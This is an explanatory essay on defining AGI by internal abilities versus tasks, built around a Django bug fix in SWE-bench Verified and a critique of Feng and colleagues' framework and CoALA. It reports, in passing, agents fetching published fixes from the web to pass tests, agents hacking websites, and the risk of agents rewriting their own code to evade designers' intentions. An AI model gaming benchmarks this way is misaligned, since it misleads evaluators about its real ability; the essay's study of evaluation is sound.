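# Defining artificial general intelligence by internal abilities, interfaces and systems, compared with task-based definitions

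## Two ways to define artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and competence of human intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments all use the term, but they disagree about what counts as AGI. Some define it by a system's cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and sometimes also by its connections to the outside world and the machinery that runs it. Others define it by the tasks a system completes, on tests or in paid work, without specifying how the system must work internally.

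### A bug repair, read two ways

A small software fix shows how the two approaches differ. Many websites run on Django, a toolkit written in the programming language Python. When a visitor logs in, one of Django's functions looks the visitor up in the database. An older version of the function did this even when it had received no username, so it made an unnecessary query. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines of code that stop the function before it queries the database if the username or password is missing.

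Suppose an AI agent receives the complaint about the wasted query, along with Django's code from before the fix. The agent finds the function and adds a check much like the programmer's, and the repaired code passes every test. Someone who defines AGI by tasks can count this as one piece of programming work that a machine can do, then ask how many others it can do. Someone who defines AGI by abilities learns less from the result. The agent may have read unfamiliar code, worked out what happens when a username is missing, and planned the smallest change that would help, or it may have seen those two lines during training and reproduced them. An agent that reasoned its way to the fix is more likely to handle bugs nobody has seen before than one that remembered it.

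### Where the term comes from

The first known use of the term combined both ideas, covering what a system is like and the work it can do. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about the arms races that future technologies might set off, Gubrud (1997) defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud emphasized the work. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can "replace human brains in tasks" that range from running a mine to planning a battle.

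The term entered AI research separately, through a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The book came out under that title in 2007.

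Goertzel wanted to avoid the rival term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built very good chess programs, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. But Goertzel doubted every word of "artificial general intelligence". No real system will ever be completely general, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

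The 2007 book described AGI partly by internal qualities, "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and partly by performance, meaning the ability to solve varied complex problems and to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Both early definitions combined internal qualities with performance, in different proportions, and later writers could adopt either part. The computer scientist Bengio (2024), explaining the term to a policy audience in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, kept the performance part, human-level capability across "a broad spectrum of cognitive skills". By then AGI had become a standard subject in security policy, the field in which Gubrud had first used the term. A later example is *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage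 and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND.

### Abilities, tasks and benchmarks

A task is a particular piece of work with a condition for success. An ability is something a system can use in many tasks, such as reasoning, memory, or metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking and the capacity to monitor and control it. The Django repair draws on the abilities to understand the complaint, find the right place among many files, reason about a missing value, and check the result. Anyone can see whether the repair worked, but the abilities have to be inferred, and one success is weak evidence for any of them.

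Researchers therefore gather tasks into benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The Django bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2024 and which became the usual test of AI programming. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a real complaint from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the fix that the project's programmers adopted. The AI gets the complaint and the old code, but not the fix or the tests. An attempt counts only if it passes all the tests. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after, so they catch a repair that breaks something else.

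A score of 80% on such a benchmark can be compared with human performance only if there is a human baseline, meaning the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of group can determine whether an AI counts as human-level. Few adults with a high-school education could fix any of the bugs in Django, so an agent that fixes half of them would far outperform that sample but still look mediocre beside Django's own programmers.

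### Model, harness and system

The example also leaves open what the score should be attributed to, because the "agent" consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software around it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) lists the harness's parts as the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way the tools' output is returned to the model, and the trimming of a conversation that has grown too long.

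In the Django repair, the harness would send the model the complaint and a list of tools. The model would reply with a command, such as a search for the login function. The harness would run the search, add the result to the conversation and call the model again, repeating this until the model submitted a change or hit a limit on time or length. The model and harness together make up the AI system. Anyone who tests an agent tests both at once, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

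Published scores are often labelled with only the model's name, which can mislead readers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Agents' results also vary from one run to the next. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. The harness did matter with some models. One harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with another model. A score therefore applies to a particular system, and much of the gap between two single runs may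 be due to chance.

### How a score can mislead about an ability

The worry that the agent might remember the Django fix is well founded. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 the task's identification number and a fragment of the complaint, but no code. The model named the right function and wrote out the programmers' new condition exactly. On other tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced fixes or the code around them. Researchers call this contamination, which means that test items or their solutions were in the training data. It is hard to avoid when a benchmark consists of famous public code.

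Recall of this kind shows that a model could have passed a test from memory. It is harder to tell how much of its score comes from memory. To investigate this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks. They renamed functions and files, moved definitions around within files, and rewrote some passages of code, while keeping the program's behavior and its bug unchanged. An agent that solves the original by reasoning about the code should do nearly as well on the disguised version.

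Pass rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models. The largest fall probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark, because Chen and colleagues had tested that model only on 300 tasks with the clearest signs of contamination. The new names caused most of the decline. In one case, an agent took 217 actions to submit the same repair it had submitted after 37 in the familiar version. Those two attempts are equal by a task-based standard, but they are very different evidence about the ability to find one's way through unfamiliar code.

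To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. Its pass rate stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that the earlier falls came mainly from lost familiarity, though the check covered one small model that solved only 19 of the tasks either way. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest of the four models, still passed 66.8% of the tasks once they were disguised, down from 72.8%. Familiarity therefore inflated these scores but did not account for most of them. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, gives some support to that reading. It compared agents' successful changes with the originals and reports too little overlap for word-for-word memory to explain them.

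An agent can also find the answer in ways the testers did not intend. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from the project's public page in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off web access. The research organisation Epoch AI also blocks the network and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Aleithan and colleagues found that the bug report or its comments already gave the solution for about a third of successful repairs.

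Looking up a published fix is sensible in ordinary programming, but most bugs that need repairing don't have one. An agent that passes a test by looking up a fix therefore shows that it can search, but gives little evidence that it can repair bugs.

A model can also fail a task because the task itself is flawed. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its earlier models could not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

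### Why the definition matters

Systems now do very well on these tests. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 422 of 447 tasks outside the hardest group, even with the network cut off. Whether that is progress towards AGI, or only progress at repairing well-known Python projects, depends on the definition of AGI. People already draw opposite conclusions from the same models. Some prominent computer scientists hold that large language models have achieved AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

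The definition of AGI can also affect business deals and regulation. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* recounts a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI also uses benchmark results in deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a test that measures the wrong thing can distort that decision. Burnell and colleagues argue that the lack of an agreed measure makes it harder for governments to write good rules. If a law took effect "at AGI", a regulator and a company could disagree about whether AGI had been achieved.

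In the three-part framework of Feng and colleagues (2024), AGI requires cognitive abilities inside the AI, interfaces for acting on the world and dealing with others, and a system that runs and joins these parts. On an ability-based definition, AGI is a system that matches people on a list of cognitive abilities, each tested separately. On a task-based definition, AGI is a system that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, whether on benchmarks or in economically valuable work, regardless of how it works internally.

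Supporters of the two kinds of definition disagree about whether high scores on reasoning and memory would predict that an agent can repair code in Django. They also disagree about an agent that can make the repair only with a search tool and a well-made harness. Some would credit the whole system with the ability, while others would judge the model separately and credit it with less. Finally, they disagree about whether any current system qualifies as artificial general intelligence.

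## The framework of internal abilities, interfaces and systems

The three-part framework comes from *How Far Are We From AGI*, a long survey of AI research by Feng, Jin and six colleagues at five American universities. They posted it in May 2024 and published a revised version that October in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They wrote it partly because researchers disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. In a poll of 138 researchers at a workshop that year, 37% thought it would take more than 20 years, while others expected it far sooner. Feng and colleagues suspected that the researchers had different obstacles in mind, and hoped that a shared account of what AGI needs would give them common ground.

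"How Far Are We From AGI" starts from a familiar idea of AGI, an AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It groups what such an AI would need into internal, interface and system dimensions, with the cognitive abilities in the internal one. Most parts of the framework have two descriptions. The "current state" description surveys what AI could do in 2023 and 2024, and the "AGI-level" description sets out what would be expected of AGI. The gap between the two is the paper's answer to the question in its title.

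For digital tools, the paper describes a current state in which language models had learned to call search engines and other programs, and were beginning to write simple tools of their own. At AGI level, a system would invent and build new tools without relying on a framework that people had designed. That gap is clear enough to suggest a research project, but there is no test or score for deciding when a system has closed it, or when one has met the other AGI-level descriptions.

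The survey's account of the "current state" is now out of date, and parts of it were becoming outdated while it was being written. One chapter says models could take in more than 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, while another describes a Google model that could take in a million. The survey also reports that a model trained specially for SWE-bench, from which the programming test described earlier was derived, could fix only the simplest bugs. By 2026, the best system in Liu and Han's tests could fix nearly all but the hardest. The survey's list of parts and its AGI-level expectations remain to be assessed, since they don't depend on these old results.

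### Four abilities inside the AI

Feng and colleagues base the internal dimension on an analogy with the brain. They write that different brain regions handle sensory processing, emotion, cognition and executive functions, so the "brain" of an AGI could also have four main components: perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition. Perception interprets input from the environment. Reasoning draws conclusions from that input and leads to action. Memory records what the system perceived and did, and metacognition draws on that record.

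The analogy between the four components and brain functions is loose. No component corresponds to emotion, which the authors mention as a brain function, and memory is a component but isn't among the brain functions they mention. Even a perfect match would show only how evolution divided up one kind of general intelligence, and another kind might work differently. The four components are a reasonable guess about what AGI needs, and the authors write only that an AGI "could" have this structure.

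The main advance in perception at the time was attaching image encoders to language models, so that models trained on text could also process images. Some developers put a connector between the two to convert images into a form the language model could use. Others changed the layers of the language model itself. The combined models were still easy to confuse, especially the smaller ones, which relied too heavily on language and did badly with sketches, multi-panel images and images altered to mislead them. AGI-level perception would combine more kinds of input and stay reliable when the input was unusual or meant to mislead.

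Reasoning was more advanced. Models solved multi-step problems better when they wrote out the intermediate steps, and some methods let them explore several lines of thought and backtrack when one failed. But they could repeat facts about causes without understanding cause and effect. They also lost track of their reasoning in long problems, made things up, misjudged their own uncertainty, and struggled to infer what other people believed. An AGI-level system would reason and plan in very different fields without retraining or human oversight.

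A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent's short-term memory is mostly the text the model is currently processing. Its long-term memory is a store of past experience and general knowledge, which can take the form of written notes or of changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Notes are easy to write and easy for people to inspect, but the model has to reread them every time it uses them. Changes to the parameters are harder to make and inspect, but take less computation to use. An AGI would manage its own memory by adding new knowledge, dropping what was out of date, checking new entries for errors and possible harm, and keeping private memories apart from shared ones.

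The last component, metacognition, usually means knowing and controlling one's own thinking. Feng and colleagues define it much more broadly, also including self-awareness, consciousness, a consistent personality, theory of mind (the ability to understand what others believe and want), and "self-evolution", in which an AI improves itself without human guidance. They do so because, they argue, other researchers define AGI by abilities that are easy to measure, such as reasoning, and may miss others that matter just as much.

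That is a fair warning, but only some of what the wide meaning covers can be tested. For instance, an agent can write notes on its own mistakes and use them on the next attempt, and anyone can check whether that attempt goes better. But the paper proposes no test for consciousness, and says it is uncertain whether AI could ever have it in a human-like form. If AGI required consciousness, nobody could currently say whether a system qualified, however well it performed.

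### Interfaces to tools, robots, agents and people

The interface dimension covers how an AI perceives and acts on what lies outside it. Feng and colleagues divide this into the digital world, the physical world and other intelligences, which are either AI agents or people.

The digital world includes websites, databases, code and other software. In the physical world, the AI works through a robot. Language models had recently made robots easier to command by turning requests in ordinary words into a series of movements. An AGI would have to understand a changing environment at least as well as a person does. It would also need fast computing on the robot or vehicle itself, since a self-driving car in traffic can't wait for an answer from a distant data center.

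One AI agent can help train another, or agents can work on the same task at the same time and exchange messages. A strong model can label training data for a smaller one, and researchers had also begun using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. For agents working together, the survey calls for reliable communication and security measures such as encryption and authentication.

The framework's approach to interfaces between AI and people builds on decades of research into how humans and computers interact. Most of that research aims to augment human intelligence rather than replace it. Under the framework, people with little knowledge of AI should be able to control the interfaces, and the benefits of using the system should outweigh the drawbacks.

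Some of these requirements fit oddly in a definition of intelligence. The survey lists affordable robot manufacturing among the things to develop for AGI-level interfaces to the physical world. Cheaper robots would help AI spread, but they wouldn't make any AI more intelligent. One could reply that the survey is a research agenda as well as a definition, and that an agenda can include whatever stands in the way of useful machines. But the survey rarely separates the two, so a reader can't always tell whether an item is a condition for being AGI or just something that would be good to have.

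### The system as infrastructure

Feng and colleagues use "systems" to mean infrastructure. Their chapter on systems covers model architectures, large-scale training, inference (running a trained model to answer requests), cost and efficiency, and computing hardware. They justify including all this by arguing that large models showed new abilities once they reached a certain size, and that engineering made that size practical. In 2024, running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters took eight high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, unless engineers found ways to reduce the hardware it needed.

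Infrastructure can also limit a particular ability. Most language models use self-attention, which in its standard form compares every token in the input with the tokens before it. The computation grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. Available computing power therefore limits how much history an agent can process at once. Researchers have tried to get around this by skipping some of the comparisons or by replacing self-attention altogether.

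In this framework, AGI would run in three kinds of places. Data centers would handle the hardest work, such as scientific discovery. Networks of computers with many different owners would run models that no single participant controls. Smaller models on personal devices would offer privacy and fast responses but would be less capable.

### Alignment as a set of constraints

Alignment is the work of making an AI act in line with human values and intentions. Feng and colleagues treat it as a fourth domain, beside the three dimensions. It covers the limits within which an AGI should use the capabilities that the dimensions require.

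In this framework, the limits on an AI's behavior depend on the interface. When an AI uses tools, it should follow instructions accurately, work efficiently and obey some basic rules, such as not using the tools to commit crimes. With other AI agents, it should also cooperate, avoid exploiting or manipulating them, and keep out of their private memories. The limits are strictest with people, where the AI should act safely even in unforeseen situations, admit that it is an AI, and never play on people's emotions. The stated reason for these differences is that tools are inanimate, agents may represent the interests of different developers, and people matter for their own sake.

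This ranking is flawed because an AI can hurt people through a tool. The survey cites research in which AI agents hacked websites without human help. Websites are digital tools, so the lightest rules would seem to apply to them, even though hacking them harms their owners and users. The survey adds that an AI in charge of machinery must put safety first, which is in effect an exception to its own ranking. Setting the limits by who could get hurt would be simpler.

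### Three levels and 17 criteria

Feng and colleagues define three levels of AGI to measure progress. Their inspiration was *Levels of AGI*, a scheme by Morris and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this scheme grades a system's performance separately from its generality and ties the grades to human percentiles.

AI at Level 1, "Embryonic AGI", matches or outperforms people on specific benchmark tasks. The paper places the AI of 2024 at this level in many domains and gives GPT-4 as an example. At Level 2, "Superhuman AGI", AI can fully replace people in real-world work, doing it better, faster and more reliably without human intervention. At Level 3, "Ultimate AGI", AI can develop itself to meet a goal, even a vague one, again without human help. The paper calls this level idealized and possibly unattainable.

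A programming assistant illustrates the levels. At Level 1, it suggests code, which a programmer has to check and often send back. At Level 2, it writes the code and the tests, and supervises the software's release. At Level 3, a single assistant coordinates several Level 2 assistants in response to a very general request, anticipates the user's concerns and offers alternatives. In the Django example, a Level 1 assistant would propose the two missing lines, while a Level 2 assistant would see the repair through until it reached the websites that need it.

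Feng and colleagues also list 17 criteria and mark the levels at which a system meets each one. The table below rearranges them by the level at which each first applies.

| Category | Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Surpasses people in specific domains | Surpasses people in real-world scenarios | Evolves by itself without human intervention |
| Internal | None | Adapts to new situations with minimal human help; generalizes knowledge across domains | Shows creativity and innovation; makes complex decisions |
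| Interface | None | Collaborates smoothly with people and other AI; learns to create new tools by itself | Keeps improving through self-learning; shows empathy and social intelligence |
| System | Stable, fast service for many users | Efficient use of data, power and computing | Automatic learning, adjustment, collaboration and deployment |
| Alignment | Follows instructions accurately | Follows a given user's preferences accurately | Aligns strongly with the values of users and society |

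A Level 1 system meets three of the criteria, a Level 2 system meets ten, and a Level 3 system meets all 17. The three Level 1 criteria are that the system beats people in some domains, runs reliably and follows instructions. None of these concerns internal abilities or interfaces, so an AI can count as "Embryonic AGI" without meeting any criteria in two of the framework's three dimensions.

The internal criteria also don't match the internal components. The paper discusses perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition at length, but the rows cover adaptation, generalization, creativity and complex decisions. Although these draw on the four components, nobody could use them to tell whether a system's memory, for example, had reached AGI level. The physical world has no row of its own either, unless "real-world scenarios" covers it.

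### A chart without measurements

A radar chart shows the four components. Each spoke stands for one quality, and a point further out means a higher score. The caption lists eleven qualities: reasoning, memory, perception and metacognition for internal abilities; tool use and links to other intelligences for interfaces; efficiency, scale and computing power for systems; and ethical abilities and safety for alignment. Each of the three levels has its own outline, and a dashed line marks human level.

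These outlines show how Feng and colleagues imagine the levels, although a reader could easily take them for test results. The paper gives no data, units or scoring method for the chart, and several spokes would be hard to score at all. It isn't clear what human level would mean for "computing power" or "scale", since both are properties of machines and nobody has agreed on a way to measure the brain in the same units. The chart therefore can't support a claim that a particular system has covered some fraction of the distance to AGI.

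Feng and colleagues were more open about another figure, a rising curve for the share of human activities in which AI had surpassed people since the 1970s. In the first version, they wrote in the caption that the numbers were their own "heuristic estimations", and they placed the curve in the introduction under a heading that declared AGI closer than ever. In the revised version, they turned that heading into a question, moved the curve to a late section on alternative perspectives, and no longer described the trend as exponential. They didn't add a similar warning to the radar chart.

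### The case for a list of parts

Even without measurements, there is a practical argument for the framework: developers can see from a single score that a system fell short, but not why. Feng and colleagues complain that almost all benchmarks report averages or percentiles, when developers would learn more from analyzing the worst failures. They also distrust attempts to combine several scores into one, because somebody has to decide how much each score counts, and that decision is usually biased.

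An agent may fail to repair the Django bug because it misunderstood the code, forgot what it read an hour earlier, lacked permission to run the tests, or ran out of time on a slow server. The score is zero in every case, but each failure needs a different fix. Someone with a list of parts knows where to look for the cause, and can also spot a part that no benchmark covers. For example, a test made of separate questions doesn't require long-term memory.

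The list can also suggest what to build, because it helps researchers identify what is missing in a way that a score of 80% doesn't. Feng and colleagues observe that systems at the first two levels can't develop by themselves, because they depend on people to collect their training data and choose their goals. They propose AI that writes code, which could act on the world through its programs and use the results both as training data and to choose its next goals. They also propose very realistic simulations, because success on hand-made benchmarks often doesn't carry over to the real world.

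This is a strong argument for having a list, though not necessarily this one. A different set of parts could work as well, and might work better if the parts were easier to test separately. The framework also doesn't rank its parts by priority. A developer who finds gaps in memory, tool use and efficiency will learn that all three need work, but not which of them is limiting the system.

### Where the framework is inconsistent

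The framework is useful only if readers can tell what belongs to each part, and "system" is the least clear term. In the chapter on infrastructure, it means architectures, training, servers and chips. In the discussion of how to test AGI, Feng and colleagues use "system level" for the AI's overall behavior, including whether it can pursue long-term goals, work with others and make ethical decisions. Their table includes criteria of both kinds. Fast service and efficient use of power concern infrastructure, while automatic learning and collaboration are closer to behavior.

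These are different things to measure. An AI could run cheaply and never crash, yet lose track of its goal after ten minutes. It would do well on the system dimension if "system" means the infrastructure, and badly if it means the whole system. Two people could apply the same framework to this AI and reach opposite verdicts without noticing that they had tested different things.

Perception also changes levels. It is one of the four internal abilities, but the advice on testing puts the ability to perceive and interpret the world at the interface level. The proposed interface tests include making sense of several kinds of input together, a central topic of the internal chapter. This could be defended by assigning a camera to the interface and understanding the picture to the mind, but the paper doesn't make that distinction.

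Self-improvement appears in almost every part of the framework. Under the name "self-evolution", it is part of metacognition, which makes it an internal ability. In the table it appears in the general, interface and system categories, and it accounts for three of the seven criteria added at Level 3. These three criteria largely repeat one requirement. Feng and colleagues could reply that improvement involves every dimension, because an AI needs some insight into its own mistakes, contact with the world to find out about them, and machinery to store what it learns. That is a sensible account of how self-improvement works, but the three criteria should then describe three different contributions.

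The written descriptions of the levels are also inconsistent with the table. In the text, a Level 2 system can make complex decisions and "might" show creativity, but the table lists both only at Level 3. The table places smooth collaboration with people and other AI at Level 2, while the text connects it with the social awareness of Level 3.

These mismatches would be easy to fix, and the paper is a self-described "living document" with yearly updates planned. It also acknowledges that its definitions are high-level and abstract. Until the mismatches are fixed, a system that makes complex decisions but can't improve itself has no clear place in the framework. The framework also has no general rule for mixed results. It doesn't specify whether a system must meet all ten criteria to reach Level 2, most of them, or only the general ones.

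The Go example shows why such a rule would help. Feng and colleagues write that very few systems have reached Level 2 outside highly specialized domains, such as the board game Go. A program that plays only Go surpasses every human player, but it doesn't generalize knowledge across domains, as the table requires at Level 2, and it is odd to call it a *general* intelligence. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by grading generality separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of their scheme, which lists AlphaZero, a champion program at Go and chess, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Feng and colleagues kept the idea of levels but made generality part of them, so a narrow system can reach a level labeled as general.

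### The missing human level

The survey opens by describing AGI as matching human intelligence, but none of its three levels is defined that way. Level 1 concerns particular benchmarks, and Level 2 is already superhuman. If an AI could do every office job about as well as an average employee, with the same need for supervision, many people would readily call it AGI. This framework would place it only at Level 1, because it neither surpasses people nor works without them.

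The AGI-level descriptions also sometimes set the standard above human ability. Memory is supposed to surpass human memory, and reasoning is supposed to work at a scale and speed far beyond ours. "AGI level" can therefore mean either as good as a person or much better, and the distance to AGI depends on which meaning the reader has in mind.

The levels have no name for the moment when AI first matches people, which is the only thing the dashed line on the radar chart could mark. A reasonable defense is that AI might never spend time at an exactly human level. Computers are fast and don't get tired, so an AI that matched people in the quality of its work would probably beat them on speed and endurance from the first day. Even so, the moment matters to anyone asking how far away AGI is.

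### Tasks decide the level

The first three chapters of the survey by Feng and colleagues define AGI by what it is made of, but the survey's levels of AGI do not. Level 1 depends on benchmark tasks and Level 2 on replacing people in real work, which are the two main kinds of task-based definition. Level 3 is harder to classify because self-evolution is more like an ability than a task, though the AI still starts from a goal it has been given.

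The wording of Level 2 gives more weight to the work a system can do than to its internal abilities. The authors call the ability to replace people the "key turning point" in the move up from Level 1. They mention learning from limited data, generalizing and adapting only afterwards, as things that such systems "might also" do. A system therefore qualifies as Level 2 because of the work it does, and the abilities describe what it will probably be like. When the authors call for more general tests of AGI, they again choose whole tasks, including making coffee in an unfamiliar apartment and earning a university degree.

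They also seem drawn to the other view. Later in the survey they ask whether superhuman play at games such as Go is true intelligence or just a powerful program searching through a huge number of moves. That question makes sense only if a system can succeed at a task without being intelligent, yet in their own scheme success at Go was enough for Level 2.

The framework is therefore a hybrid. Its dimensions describe abilities and machinery, while its levels mostly describe performance. Feng and colleagues could reasonably say they intended this, since an engineer can specify a bridge by the load it must carry and still need a list of its components. On this reading, the levels define the goal, and the three dimensions are a theory of what it takes to get there. Feng and colleagues call the dimensions "requisite capability frameworks", which fits this reading well.

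It also defends much of the framework against the complaint that its parts are vague, because a theory can start out rough and improve. But it means that the list of parts could turn out to be wrong. If an AI replaced people across most kinds of work without one of the listed parts, that part was never a requirement for Level 2. Self-awareness is the part most likely to prove unnecessary. It isn't among the table's criteria for any level, and it appears in the text only as a possible "spark" at Level 3, which, according to the paper, may be out of reach.

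## What each dimension contributes when an agent does a task

Feng and colleagues' framework lists parts but doesn't show how they work together when an agent does a task. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out a more explicit design, CoALA, for AI systems that use a language model to decide what to do and do it. CoALA specifies where an agent keeps information, what actions it can take and how it chooses among them.

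### Memories, actions and decisions

Sumers and colleagues borrowed their structure from cognitive architectures, computer programs that imitate human thinking. Soar, one of the best known, dates from the 1980s. It stores rules of the form "if this is true, do that", compares them with the current situation and applies the one that fits best. Such programs needed many hand-written rules and worked only where someone could describe the situation in formal logic. A language model avoids both problems because it takes in ordinary text and has learned from the internet how to continue it. But a model by itself lacks the lasting memory and the procedure for choosing actions that the old architectures had.

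In CoALA, working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as its goal, the latest observations and its conclusions so far. The agent's code builds the model's input from part of working memory and writes the model's output back to it. Long-term memory consists of episodic memory, which records what the agent did before, semantic memory, which holds facts about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to do things. In the Django repair, an earlier failed attempt would be an episodic memory, the location of the login code a semantic one, and a script that runs the tests a procedural one. Procedural memory also includes the model's parameters, which hold much of its programming skill.

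Internal actions affect only these memories. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning draws new conclusions from what is in working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Learning can be as simple as saving a note. An agent could also learn by rewriting its own code, which Sumers and colleagues consider much riskier because it can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions. External actions involve the world outside the agent. They include physical actions such as moving a robot arm, digital actions such as running a command, and dialogue with people or other agents.

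The agent chooses its actions in a repeating decision cycle. It uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one, executes it and observes the result. Many agents skip some of these stages. ReAct, an early agent, reasons once, proposes a single action and executes it. Tree of Thoughts, a method for solving puzzles, proposes several partial solutions, scores them and backtracks when one looks bad. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, saves the code for each skill that worked and builds harder skills from it.

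CoALA's external actions match the interface dimension almost exactly, since Feng and colleagues also distinguish the physical world, the digital world and other intelligences. Reasoning and memory are two of their four internal abilities. The other two, metacognition and perception, fit less well. CoALA has no metacognition module, although an agent that evaluates its own proposals performs part of that function, and perception mostly happens at the interface, where images become text before the model reasons about them. The decision cycle belongs to the system dimension, in the sense of the system as a whole, because it makes all the parts work towards one goal.

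CoALA has no counterpart to infrastructure such as chips and servers. Sumers and colleagues do mention that calls to a model are slow and need a lot of computation, so an agent has to weigh the benefit of further planning against the time and computation it takes. Leaving infrastructure out is reasonable for a blueprint, since an agent has the same design on a fast server as on a slow one, though its results may differ.

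### One repair, step by step

An agent built this way might repair the Django login bug as follows.

| Step | Kind of action in CoALA | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The harness puts the complaint and a list of tools into working memory | Observation | Interface |
| The agent looks up its notes on earlier Django repairs and finds the command that runs the tests | Retrieval | Internal |
| The model works out that the wasted query probably comes from the code that checks logins | Reasoning | Internal |
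| The agent searches the code and opens the function | Digital action | Interface |
| The model sees that a missing username still leads to a query, and thinks of two places to add a check | Reasoning and proposal | Internal |
| The agent compares the two fixes and picks the smaller one | Evaluation and selection | Internal and whole-system |
| The agent edits the file and runs the tests | Digital actions | Interface |
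| A test fails because of a typing mistake, so the agent goes back, corrects it and runs the tests again | New decision cycles | Whole-system |
| The agent saves a note on where the login code is | Learning | Internal |
| The agent submits the repair and stops | Digital action | Interface and whole-system |

Infrastructure has no row because every row depends on it. Each call to the model runs on a server, and each test run uses processor time and memory.

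The internal steps and the interface steps also depend on each other. The model couldn't reason about the missing username until a search had fetched the function, and the search was useful only because the model had worked out what to look for. A successful repair therefore gives little idea of how much each dimension contributed. Failures are more informative, especially when a tester causes them on purpose.

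### Breaking one part at a time

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built a collection of failures by taking runs in which agents had succeeded and inserting a fault, such as a pointless loop or an early stop, that made the task fail. They therefore knew what had gone wrong, which is rarely true of a failure that happens by itself. We can apply the same method to the Django agent as a thought experiment.

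A lack of lasting memory may not hurt an agent during a short repair, because everything it needs fits in working memory. During a longer one, the agent reopens the same files or retries a fix that has already failed. A tester can check the cause by putting the forgotten fact back into the model's input. If the agent then succeeds, its memory was at fault, but if it still overlooks the fact, the fault is more likely in its reasoning.

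Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a failure of this kind in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers wanted idle sessions to resume faster, so they had the software delete the model's older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The model itself hadn't changed, but the agent kept working without its reasons for what it had already done, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

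An agent without permission to run tests fails differently. It may still submit the right two lines, since the repair is simple, but it can't check them, so a typo that one test run would have exposed stays in the final version. The log shows a command followed by a refusal. If the agent has permission but mistypes the command, the score may be the same, but the log shows a command error instead. The tester can confirm that the missing permission caused the failure by granting it and changing nothing else.

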